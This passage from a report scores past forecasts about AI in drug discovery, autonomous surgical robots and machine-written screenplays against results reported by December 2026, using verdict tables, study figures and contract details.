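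| Who | When | What | Deadline | Verdict | Years late or early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niven Narain, Berg | 2015 | Half the time and cost to bring a drug to market | None given | Not met | – |
| Recursion | 2016 | Treatments for 100 genetic diseases | About 2026 | Not met | Less than 1 so far |
| Microsoft | 2016 | Cancer "solved" | September 2026 | Not met | Less than 1 so far |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | 2016 | All diseases cured, prevented or managed | 2100 | Not yet due | – |
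| Exscientia | 2017 | Drug candidates in a quarter of the time and at a quarter of the cost | None given | Met in a narrower form (time, on at least one project) | – |
| BenevolentAI | 2018 | Drug development 60% more efficient than average | None given | Not met | – |

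## Surgery: forecasts against experiments and hospital use

Surgical robots need a regulator's permission before hospitals can use them. Forecasters in 2016 expected robots to take part in many more operations, and some expected them to operate without a surgeon at the controls. By December 2026 robots were common in operating rooms, though less common than surgeons had predicted, and surgeons still controlled almost everything the robots did. Laboratory robots could perform parts of some operations alone, mostly on tissue from dead animals.

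### The promises

The best-funded promises came from Verb Surgical, which Johnson & Johnson announced in December 2015 as a joint venture with Verily, a sister company of Google. In an April 2016 interview, republished as SurgRob's *Interview with Verb Surgical's CEO* (2016), chief executive Scott Huennekens said that Verb's product would arrive "before five years". He predicted that in ten years every operating room in the United States, Europe and Japan would be a "digital surgery" room, where computers would identify tissue on a screen and help surgeons make decisions, with robotic arms as an optional tool. He hoped to bring the cost of using the robot below $100 an operation, compared with an estimated $1,000 or more for the leading robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, if a hospital used it once a day.

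Huennekens said Verb's robot would differ from Google's driverless car because "there will always be a surgeon there", as Toh (2016) reported in *Rise of the Surgical Robot and What Doctors Want*. In the same article, the device maker Medtronic expected to launch a robot before mid-2018. American surgeons told RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, that they expected about 35% of operations to involve robots in five years, up from 15%.

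The forecasts about autonomy mostly followed one experiment. In May 2016 researchers at Children's National, a hospital in Washington, DC, reported that their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, had stitched pig intestines together. Peter Kim, a surgeon on the team, said that with the right partner some or all of the technology could be in commercial tools "probably within the next two, no more than three years", according to GeekWire. He was vaguer about the FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, telling Science Friday's *Would You Trust a Robot to Perform Your Surgery?* (2016) that approval would "take a few years". He also thought it would be easy to adapt the technology to remove gallbladders or appendixes, according to HealthyWomen's *Can Robots Outperform Surgeons in the Operating Room?*

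Some journalists made much stronger claims. The Week's *This robot surgeon could revolutionize operations* said STAR could do everything a human surgeon can, "only better", although it had done just one kind of stitching. Colvin's *Why We Should Care About the Autonomous Robot That Just Performed Surgery* (2016) said robots were "clearly on their way" to doing surgery, and approved of Peter Kim's comparison with driverless cars.

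Blake Hannaford, who ran a surgical robotics laboratory at the University of Washington, called the experiment a breakthrough but told GeekWire that its limitations showed that "automation assistance will not come to the operating room soon". The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2053 for machines that could outperform surgeons.

### What counts as autonomous

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, grade robots from Level 1 to Level 5 by how much they decide and do on their own. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a similar scale that adds a Level 0 for no autonomy.

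| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Ordinary hand-held instruments |
| 1: Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | Da Vinci |
| 2: Task autonomy | Carries out a set task that the surgeon has chosen | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Plans a task for the individual patient and performs it once the surgeon agrees | TSolution One, which mills bone for new knees and hips |
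| 4: High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure under supervision | Laser eye surgery, on a generous reading |
| 5: Full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | None outside science fiction |

Experts disagree about the upper levels. Lee and colleagues place the bone-milling robot at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* places such robots at Level 4, together with the lasers that reshape the cornea. Both machines cut while a surgeon watches, following a plan the surgeon has already approved. Following an approved plan is much easier than deciding what to do when an artery isn't in the expected place.

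The da Vinci, the machine most people picture when they hear "surgical robot", is near the bottom of the scale. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified view from inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. The robot copies those movements with tiny instruments at the ends of its arms. This gives the surgeon steadier and more flexible tools, but the robot cannot remove a gallbladder on its own. Strickland described it as "not automated at all" in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices".

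### Stitching intestines

STAR had to rejoin the two ends of a cut intestine. The stitches have to be tight and evenly spaced, because a leak can kill the patient. Surgeons first opened the pig's abdomen with a large incision, cut the intestine and marked the ends with fluorescent paint. One camera tracked the marks while another recorded the area in 3D. The software used both to plan the stitches and changed the plan as the tissue moved.

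The team tried this on tissue from dead pigs and then on four live piglets. Experienced surgeons did the same job by hand, with keyhole instruments, and with a da Vinci robot. STAR's stitches were more even and withstood nearly twice as much pressure before leaking, according to PBS's *New Robot Surgeon Sews Up Pig Intestines*. STAR made about as many mistakes as surgeons sewing by hand. It took more than 20 minutes, while a surgeon could finish in less than ten.

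People helped STAR in about 40% of its runs, by adjusting the plan or, in one video, by holding the thread. They also did everything before the stitching. Hannaford pointed out that surgeons often join intestines with staplers, which take seconds, so the task did not justify such elaborate equipment. His objection weakens the case for buying a STAR, but the experiment was good evidence that a machine could sew soft, moving tissue.

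By January 2022 some of the same researchers, now at Johns Hopkins University, had adapted STAR for keyhole surgery, in which instruments enter through small incisions. It joined the intestines of four live pigs, and the team reported that its stitches were more consistent than surgeons'. Robotics 24/7's headline, *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance*, slightly overstates the robot's independence, because an operator chose between plans that the software proposed. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* more accurately describes the operation as supervised by humans. STAR's task was still sewing intestines, and it still relied on fluorescent markers and a special camera.

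### Learning to clip and cut

The Johns Hopkins team's next system, SRT-H, learned its movements by imitating people recorded operating a da Vinci, whereas engineers had programmed surgeons' techniques into STAR. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the recordings lasted about 17 hours, covered 34 gallbladders from dead pigs, and included video and the movements of the robot's arms. That article reports about 16,000 short labelled sequences, while the *SRT-H* project page (2025) reports 18,000 demonstrations.

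Two neural networks control the robot. Every three seconds, the first takes recent images from the camera inside the body and outputs an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder or place the second clip. The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If something has gone wrong, the first network can output a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". To train the robot to recover from mistakes, the team deliberately put it into bad positions, such as after a missed grasp, and recorded a person correcting them.

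*SRT-H* (Ji Woong Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. The robot completed all 17 tasks on each one, including gripping the duct and artery, placing clips on them and cutting between the clips. It corrected its own mistakes about six times per operation, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. In one case it moved to clip the duct and artery together, then changed course and clipped only one.

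The corrections matter because small errors add up over a long operation. If each of 17 tasks had a 97% chance of success and the robot could never recover from a mistake, it would complete all 17 only about 60% of the time (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60). Even at 99% per task, it would fail in about one operation in six.

Eight successes in eight attempts is a good result, but eight attempts are too few to establish a high success rate. A robot with a true success rate of 69% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were smoother. People loaded new clips and swapped its tools, as a nurse would for a surgeon.

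Axel Krieger, a leader of the project, called the work "really a full procedure", but the robot performed only the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal. The tissue was also outside a body, so it did not bleed or move with breathing. The team did test the robot with red dye that looked like blood, which was not in its training data, and it still performed well. This suggests the robot can handle a change in colour, but the test did not show whether it can handle continued bleeding from a cut artery.

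### Live rabbits in 2026

By 2025 a different group had trained robots in simulation to do three assisting tasks in a live animal, including holding tissue aside and placing clips. In September 2026 a South Korean team reported that a robot had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits, using movements it had learned from a surgeon (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*).

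The team attached small sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded a surgeon's movements on four other live rabbits. After filtering, it had 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. It used them to train software that controlled two general-purpose robot arms, one with a grasper and the other with an instrument that cuts tissue using an electric current.

In each operation, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. The robot then gripped and lifted the appendix, moved the second instrument into place and made the cut in 15 to 34 seconds. The surgeon pressed a key to tell the software which of the four stages it was in, and could take back control at any time. In the fourth rabbit, however, a safety limit stopped an arm at the handover before the learned software had moved it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week without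 visible problems.

The keypress was a substantial contribution because the robot could perform each movement but couldn't detect when to start the next one. The software was supposed to recognise the stages from video, but in the live operations it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among four stages. Yee and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim full autonomy.

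Peter Kim said in 2016 that these two operations would be easy adaptations. Robots performed parts of them nine and ten years later, using imitation learning instead of STAR's programmed technique. No robot of this kind seems to have operated on a person yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients.

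Robots have worked much more independently on rigid parts of the body. In September 2017, a robot in Xi'an, China, fitted two dental implants in a woman's jaw while staff watched. But a jawbone keeps its shape, so the robot could follow a plan that people had made from a scan.

### Why soft tissue is hard

A surgeon can clamp a leg to keep the bone where the scan showed it, but an intestine moves when the patient breathes, and it slides and changes shape when an instrument touches it. A plan that was correct to the millimetre can be wrong a few seconds later. The robot also has trouble seeing the boundaries between organs because, as Peter Kim told Science Friday, everything is a different shade of pink. If blood covers whatever the robot was tracking, the robot has to stop the bleeding before it can see properly again.

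Patients also vary more than practice materials do. *SurgVIL* (2026) trained a robot to handle a needle partly from surgical videos. The robot succeeded 85% of the time on a practice pad but only 5% on pig tissue. Skills learned with one surface, camera and lighting may transfer poorly to a new patient.

More data would help, but it is scarce. Most keyhole operations still use hand-held instruments and leave behind only video, which doesn't directly record how far or at what angle the surgeon moved each instrument. When Yee and colleagues estimated an instrument's position from video, the typical error was about 11 millimetres. In their simulations, an error of less than 3 millimetres kept the robot from lifting the appendix reliably. Their sensors could eventually collect recordings from thousands of ordinary operations, but so far they have collected a few hours of recordings from rabbits.

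### What hospitals use

Lee and colleagues searched almost 38,000 records and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023, counting older robots with new functions.

| Level | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% |

The three Level 3 robots mill bone, take samples from the prostate and collect hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015, so the most autonomous surgical robots in American hospitals predate most of the forecasts. The count stops in December 2023, so it may miss newer machines.

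Hannaford's 2016 forecast that automation would not come soon was right for the kind of surgery STAR attempted, but AquaBeam, one of the Level 2 robots, is a partial exception. The FDA cleared it in 2017, and it removes soft tissue automatically. However, it follows a map that the surgeon has approved using ultrasound images, and it does not have to sew.

Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning functions in their FDA submissions. These functions helped to match scans to the patient's body, steer the camera and take measurements. The makers of three more robots advertised AI that did not appear in the robots' FDA summaries. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* calls camera control a natural place to start because it relieves surgeons of a routine task and leaves the decisions to them.

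Surgeon-controlled robots are now widely used. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. Almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). If that figure is comparable with RBC's, the share has risen by about one percentage point a year since 2016, compared with the four points a year that surgeons expected.

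Verb never sold a robot. In 2016 Huennekens said that about $250 million would take the project to market. *Verb Surgical debuts robot-assisted surgery prototype* (Faulkner, 2017) reported him saying in January 2017 that the prototype was finished and development was "on track". Investment later reached about $500 million, but the robot was still a prototype and would launch no earlier than 2020, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How this Alphabet, J&J startup is using robotics, machine learning*. Verily then left the venture, four years after it was founded, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy the rest of Verb, MedTech Dive reported.

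Johnson & Johnson unveiled a successor, Ottava, in 2020. Surgeons first used it on patients in a trial in April 2025, and the company asked the FDA to authorise it in January 2026. Even if Ottava counts as Verb's product, the company applied to sell it almost five years after Huennekens's deadline. Ottava leaves the surgeon in control, as Huennekens said Verb's robot would.

Medtronic had a shorter delay. Surgeons first used its robot, Hugo, on a patient in 2021, about three years after the company had planned to launch it.

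### What a regulator would need to see

Most surgical robots have had an easier route to market than drugs. Of the 49 that Lee and colleagues found, 44 used a process in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and only 19 had clinical test data. The FDA treats all of them as moderate-risk devices, which makes sense while a surgeon controls the robot or approves its next action.

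A robot that chose its own actions would not fit this process well. Lee and colleagues note that the FDA might class Level 4 and Level 5 robots as high-risk, which would require much stronger evidence and more time and money. Such a robot might also count as practising medicine, which in the United States is mainly a matter for medical bodies, not the FDA. Someone would also have to decide who was responsible when it injured a patient.

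Much of the evidence would have to come from patients. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. By the same calculation that applies to driverless cars, a robot would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. SRT-H has done eight, on dead tissue. Americans have about 700,000 gallbladder removals a year, which is enough for a trial, but a hospital could ethically start only with a surgeon watching each operation and ready to take over. The trial would then measure the safety of the robot and surgeon together, and would provide less evidence about the robot alone.

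The regulator could not rely on how well the software copies recorded surgeons, either. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in simulation. When they let more of the vision network adapt to the recordings, the software predicted the surgeon's movements more accurately, but the share of runs with a dangerous movement rose from 6% to 69%. A small error can move the instruments into a position that no recording covers, and the software may then make a larger error. The regulator would therefore need to see the robot operate with different cameras and in different hospitals, and hand back control in the middle of a cut.

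### Verdicts

The table separates claims about what robots could do in a laboratory from claims about what hospitals would buy and use. Peter Kim's claim about gallbladders and appendixes had no deadline, so it is scored on what robots had done by December 2026. Huennekens's term "digital surgery" was loose, but his forecast was wrong under any reasonable definition, because in many operating rooms the video is still the only record of a keyhole operation.

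| Who | When | What | Setting | Deadline | Verdict | Years late or early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kim, STAR | 2016 | STAR's technology easily adapted to remove gallbladders or appendixes | Laboratory | None given | Met in a narrower form (parts of the operations, by newer systems) | – |
| Peter Kim, STAR | 2016 | Some of STAR's technology in commercial surgical tools | Hospital | 2019 | Met in a narrower form (a camera attachment from the start-up he founded, cleared in 2021) | About 2 late |
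| Blake Hannaford | 2016 | Automation does not reach the operating room "soon" | Hospital | None given | Met in a narrower form (true of stitching) | – |
| Medtronic | 2016 | Launch of a surgical robot | Hospital | Mid-2018 | Met late | About 3 late |
| US surgeons (RBC survey) | 2016 | About 35% of operations involve robots | Hospital | 2021 | Not met | 5 so far |
| Scott Huennekens, Verb | 2016 | Verb's surgical system on the market | Hospital | 2021 | Not met | 5 so far |
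| Scott Huennekens, Verb | 2016 | Every operating room in the US, Europe and Japan "digital" | Hospital | April 2026 | Not met | Less than 1 so far |

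## Screenwriting: forecasts against films, reader tests and contracts

In 2016 the British director Oscar Sharp and Ross Goodwin, an AI researcher at New York University, made *Sunspring*, a nine-minute science fiction film, from a script that a machine wrote. They started after AlphaGo's victory at Go, according to Ars Electronica's *Sunspring* (2017), and made the film for a contest at the Sci-Fi London festival that gave each team 48 hours. Thomas Middleditch, star of the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, played the lead. The film finished in the contest's top ten, according to the University of Otago's *When Annalee met Benjamin*.

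### How the network wrote *Sunspring*

The program, called Benjamin, was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Goodwin trained it on hundreds of science fiction scripts, including all of *The X-Files*, according to Big Think's *AI Computer Wrote This Movie, and It's, Uh, Interesting*. Such a network typically processes text one letter at a time and keeps a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers, that it updates after each letter. It then gives a probability for every letter that could come next. During training, software compares these probabilities with the actual next letter and adjusts the network slightly, millions of times. To produce new text, the network picks a likely letter, adds it to the end and repeats.

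Training to predict the next letter can teach a network spelling, script layout and the style of stage directions, since those depend mostly on the last line or two. A plot depends on events from many pages earlier. The LSTM's inventors designed it to hold information longer than earlier networks could, but its memory still fades. Training also does little to teach it to follow a plot, because remembering a gun from page two barely helps to predict the next letter on page six. One of Benjamin's stage directions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Screenwriters' Jobs Are Not Threatened by AI*, is "He is standing in the stars and sitting on the floor." Each half could come from a real script about space, but the two contradict each other even within one short sentence.

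The cast and crew made up for some of this. Overland describes the finished film as loosely centred on a love triangle on a spaceship. Robert Marks, the Baylor University engineer who wrote the Mind Matters article, noted that Sharp had moved a phone call from another part of the script. He credited the film's apparent structure to the acting, music and editing, so its top-ten place is weak evidence about Benjamin's writing.

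Marks also described an attempt from about 1960 with the opposite weakness. Douglas Ross of MIT wrote rules for a very short western in which a sheriff confronts a bank robber. The program kept track of what the robber was holding and how drunk each man was. Its plots usually made sense but hardly varied, and in one the robber spun the cylinder of his gun forever while the sheriff drank one whiskey after another.

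### The predictions

Hardly anyone made a dated forecast about AI screenwriting between 2015 and 2018. Sharp and Goodwin promised little. Goodwin told Ars Technica that their AI screenwriter, Benjamin, was a tool, then conceded that "we need a new word for it", which can't be scored as a forecast. They followed *Sunspring* with *It's No Game* in 2017, starring David Hasselhoff, and *Zone Out* in 2018. McKernan (2018) said that Benjamin wrote, directed, scored and performed *Zone Out*, and called the film the start of robot filmmaking.

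Marks was the clearest sceptic. In August 2018, he said that AI did not threaten screenwriters' jobs and that AI films might improve someday, "but don't expect creativity". He also argued that a network trained on science fiction could only write more science fiction. That was a fair description of Benjamin, but a developer could avoid this limitation by also training a network on other kinds of writing.

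The best-known forecast to give a date came shortly after the 2015 to 2018 period. In January 2020 the *Guardian* reported that ScriptBook, a Belgian company that analysed screenplays, expected AI to write better scripts than people within about five years. ArtsJournal's summary of the article, *Hollywood Is Turning To AI To Decide What Movies To Make* (2020), noted that machines were not yet writing usable scripts.

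ScriptBook's main product evaluated scripts written by people. A studio uploaded a screenplay, and about five minutes later the software predicted its age rating, audience and box office takings. Best Practice AI reports that ScriptBook trained the software on 6,500 scripts and claimed an 84% success rate for the films it recommended, three times the human rate. ScriptBook's founder, Nadira Azermai, also said that the software had identified, after their release, 22 of 32 Sony films that lost money. That is 69%, the same share that a program would catch on average by rejecting 69% of all scripts at random. The claim means little without the number of profitable films that the software would also have rejected.

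The 2016 survey of AI researchers had dates for a bestselling book and a hit song, which the next section scores.

### What language models changed

Large language models do the same basic job as Benjamin, predicting what comes next in a text, but with a different design and far more data. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network that can refer directly to every earlier word within its range instead of relying on a fading memory. It also trains efficiently on many chips at once, which let OpenAI train GPT-3, released in 2020, on tens of thousands of times as much text as a few hundred scripts contain. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. The ability to write scenes came from these general models, which nobody had built for film. Few people foresaw this when *Sunspring* came out, partly because the transformer did not yet exist. The text predictors they could try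 wrote nonsense, so it was natural to think that a coherent story would require a separate breakthrough in understanding or creativity. Even after GPT-3 had written an opinion article for the *Guardian*, RedShark News published *Hollywood need not fear, AI is rubbish at scripts*.

### Scenes that professionals find passable

The best direct test of AI scripts used scenes from Chinese television. In *Beyond Direct Generation*, Lei, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 professional screenwriters to score versions of 32 scenes from four series. The screenwriters did not know who or what had written each version. The AI systems received an outline of the scene, the story so far and descriptions of the characters. Scores were on a 12-point scale, where 6 to 7 meant acceptable, 8 meant good, and 9 to 10 meant excellent.

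| Author of the scene | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human screenwriters | 9.75 |
| Lei and colleagues' system | 8.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.69 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 3.43 |

The winning AI system used one model to write the scene as prose, describing only what a viewer could see or hear, and a second model to turn the prose into a script. A version that wrote the script in one step scored only 5.13. The 75% win rate that Lei and colleagues report for their system was against other AI models, not people.

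General-purpose chatbots could therefore already write an acceptable scene in 2025, at least from a good outline. The outlines helped the AI a lot, because the researchers had extracted them from finished professional scripts with plots invented by people. But the test may have favoured the human versions, since the judges worked in Chinese television and could have recognised some scenes. Most of the researchers worked for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, the model behind their system.

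Writers who tried a tool from Google DeepMind also found it better at structure than at style. The tool, Fabula, plans a story before writing any of it. It sets out what happens in each scene and what the audience should learn and feel, then divides the scene into short "beats" and writes a few lines for each. It also gives every important character an objective, an obstacle and something to lose. For *Fabula* (2026), Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues held interviews or writing sessions with 42 experts, including screenwriters, playwrights, producers and professors.

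Several participants praised how Fabula broke an idea into workable scenes, and one would have been "pretty happy" with its script as a human writer's first draft. Others called the writing generic or corny. One said Fabula was "not great at dialogue", and another said it did not understand irony. Attempts to make it write like Bertolt Brecht or Harold Pinter failed. The participants were recruited through personal networks, knew they were using AI and had at most 90 minutes with the tool. Fabula ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, cheap model that Google has since replaced, so the complaints may be partly out of date.

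Automatic judges that favour consistency may remain a problem for later models. The developers improved Fabula with a judge that rated stories against 63 guidelines from writing manuals and creativity tests. Several of the guidelines penalised inconsistencies, and Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge might filter out the oddities that experienced writers use as starting points. *CML-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI film scripts, measures coherent dialogue, consistent characters and reasonable plots. Its scores agreed well with human preferences, but a script could do well on all three measures and still be dull.

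The gap was larger in earlier comparisons of short stories. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which stories by language models passed three to ten times fewer creativity tests than stories by successful professionals. It also cites a study in which researchers prompted models for many stories and found the same plot elements recurring, whereas human writers rarely repeated each other's plots. A reader can't notice this from one AI story, but a studio that commissioned 50 AI scripts probably would.

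### Short passages that readers prefer

AI has done better in blind tests of prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words that people and AI models wrote in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The human writers were 28 students and graduates of leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They and the models received the same 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and detailed notes on what should happen in the passage.

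The researchers then showed readers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI, and asked which was better written. In separate comparisons, they asked which was closer to the author's style. The judges were 516 college-educated general readers and the same 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work.

In the first round, ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the instructions alone. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They cut each author's books into short excerpts, had AI describe what happened in each, and trained the model to recreate each excerpt from its description. They left the excerpts that the human writers had imitated out of the training.

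Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make the differences look larger than they are. Their ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that a reader picks the human one. If readers pick the AI passage with probability p, this gives:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The odds ratio of 8.16 for style therefore means that experts preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing in about 74% of comparisons, not 89%. The table gives all the results as percentages.

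| Readers | AI method | Chose AI for quality | Chose AI for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Instructions only | 27% | 29% |
| General readers | Instructions only | 57% | 51% |
| MFA writers | Fine-tuned | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 70% | 80% |

Expert readers clearly preferred human writing to that of ordinary chatbots, but they preferred the chatbots' writing after the chatbots received further training. General readers slightly preferred the chatbots' writing even before that training. These general readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so their average preference combines very different tastes.

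The fine-tuned model beat MFA writers imitating Han Kang, which is much easier than beating Han Kang herself. Imitation is also an odd test for writers who have spent years developing their own voices. Still, these were skilled writers with no time limit, and the models they competed against are now more than two years old. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for the MFA writers, though the AI text would need a lot of editing to become a book.

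Readers also preferred AI writing in a *New York Times* quiz, but by a smaller margin. Of more than 86,000 participants, 54% preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The newspaper had asked AI to choose a strong piece of existing writing and produce its own version, according to a quotation in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, so people had again supplied the starting point.

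In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read doubts that such quizzes measure quality at all. He suggests that readers first guess which passage is human and then prefer it. He cites an experiment in which people correctly identified whether a poem was human or AI only 46.6% of the time, worse than chance, perhaps because they mistook difficult human poems for machine-made nonsense. Read's suggestion also fits the MFA results. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbots' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so the experts may have stopped penalising AI passages because they no longer recognised them. But the fine-tuned passages also contained fewer clichés, which would improve them regardless of who readers thought wrote them.

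Authorship labels affect how readers judge writing. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or false labels. Both the people and the models favoured passages labelled as human-written. A film that credits AI with its script would probably face the same prejudice.

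AI prose also remains recognisable to other AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that two leading models could name the company behind 98% of texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. People are less sure. The writer who went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of AI use in May 2026, but accusations don't establish that AI wrote the story.

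### From 450 words to a feature film

A feature script runs to roughly 20,000 words, so a 450-word passage is about 2% of one. A passage that short can show whether a writer controls tone, rhythm and a character's voice, but not whether a detail from the first ten minutes pays off in the last ten, or whether the hero changes for believable reasons. Benjamin's phrases in *Sunspring* also often sounded fine, but they didn't make sense when viewers tried to connect them.

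Today's models keep track of a story far better than Benjamin did, but Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because the models of the time could not sustain a long narrative, though the researchers expected that to change. Nobody seems to have published a blind comparison of complete AI feature scripts with professional ones, so we don't know how much of the gap between them remains.

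A script also differs from prose because audiences don't read it. Actors can make weak dialogue work, as they did in *Sunspring*, and good dialogue can suffer from poor directing. If a film made from an AI script succeeded, there would still be some doubt about how much credit the script deserved.

### Films with AI in the credits

The closest thing to a fair test so far is *The Last Screenwriter*, a 2024 feature by the Swiss director Peter Luisi that credits its script to ChatGPT. A London cinema cancelled the premiere after public complaints. The film shows that a crew can shoot a feature from a chatbot's script, but not that audiences would pay to see one.

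On 4 December 2026, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in a Los Angeles cinema. AI made every image in the film, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), and only about 31 people worked on it, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). The film is a milestone for image generation, but it doesn't count here as an AI screenplay, because a film with AI-generated images can still have a human writer.

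### The strike and the contracts

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, with AI among the main disputes. The strikers did not necessarily believe that AI could do their jobs. One of them, Adam Conover, quoted by Queen Mary University of London, said he was worried about companies using technology that was "not in fact very good". A studio that wants to pay writers less only needs AI to produce a draft that someone else can fix.

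Writers could return to work on 27 September 2023, according to DLA Piper (2023). Under the new contract, companies can't treat AI text as source material or consider it when they decide writing credits, according to Script Revolution's *Authentic Intelligence vs. Artificial Intelligence in Screenwriting*. Without these rules, a studio could generate a poor first draft, hire a writer to repair it, pay only the lower rate for a rewrite and give the writer only part of the credit.

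Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to. The title of Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* is an exaggeration, because studios can still give writers AI material as long as they disclose where it came from.

Guild members approved the next contract on 24 April 2026, as Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. It runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections, according to the WGA. Companies must now notify the guild if they license writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but this does not give it a veto.

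Studios that have signed the contract therefore can't hire AI as a screenwriter in the ordinary sense, however good it becomes. They also have less to gain from replacing writers than the $81 figure suggests. The new minimum for rewriting a high-budget film's entire script is $57,500, which is small next to the cost of making the film. The guild says there are fewer jobs for writers than before, but it attributes this to the industry shrinking.

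### Copyright, Oscars and private use

Copyright gives studios another reason to employ people. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld this rule in a case about an AI-generated picture. In the Office's view, writing a prompt does not usually make someone the author of the output, though people can claim copyright in what they add or rearrange. A studio that filmed an unedited AI script would still own its footage, but it might not be able to stop a rival from reusing the dialogue.

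The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* now also requires screenplays to be written by humans to be eligible. The rule will be hard to enforce when a writer uses AI privately and edits the result.

Many screenwriters probably use AI. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that about 34% used it covertly before the 2023 strikes and that 68% used it by 2024, and attributes the rise to the contract, which made some uses respectable. Both figures are uncertain because people who hide their use of a tool may also hide it from a survey. The tools also improved a great deal over the same period, which could explain part of the rise. The figures include formatting, outlining and brainstorming, which are very different from having AI write the script.

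Other evidence is anecdotal. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, repeats a report that a producer saved weeks by having AI write a treatment (a prose summary of a planned film) and insisted on keeping it secret. Longreads' *Hollywood's being reshaped by generative AI* (2025) reports that some screenwriters call AI a gimmick and others call it a revolution. Because some use is secret, nobody can count the AI-drafted scenes that viewers may already have watched.

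### Verdicts

ScriptBook's forecast dates from 2020, after the period this report covers, and is included only because it named a deadline. Professionals who compared human and AI scenes gave the human ones higher scores. The forecast's supporters could cite readers who prefer AI prose, but those readers were not judging scripts.

Marks set no deadlines, so his predictions are scored as of December 2026. If he expected AI scripts to stay close to *Sunspring*, he was too pessimistic, because professionals were rating AI scenes as acceptable seven years later. But he allowed that AI films might improve "someday", so his error can't be measured in years. Nobody in the table forecast that AI scripts would be merely passable, as they have turned out to be.

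| Who | When | What | Kind of claim | Deadline | Verdict | Years late or early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Marks | 2018 | AI films may improve but will not be creative | Ability to write | None given | Met in a narrower form (AI stories passed some creativity tests, but far fewer than professionals' did) | – |
| Robert Marks | 2018 | AI does not threaten screenwriters' jobs | Being hired to write | None given | Met in a narrower form (studios still hire people, but writers had to strike for protection) | – |
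| ScriptBook | 2020 | AI writes better scripts than people | Being preferred to human writers | About January 2025 | Not met | About 2 so far |

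## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, scored ten years on

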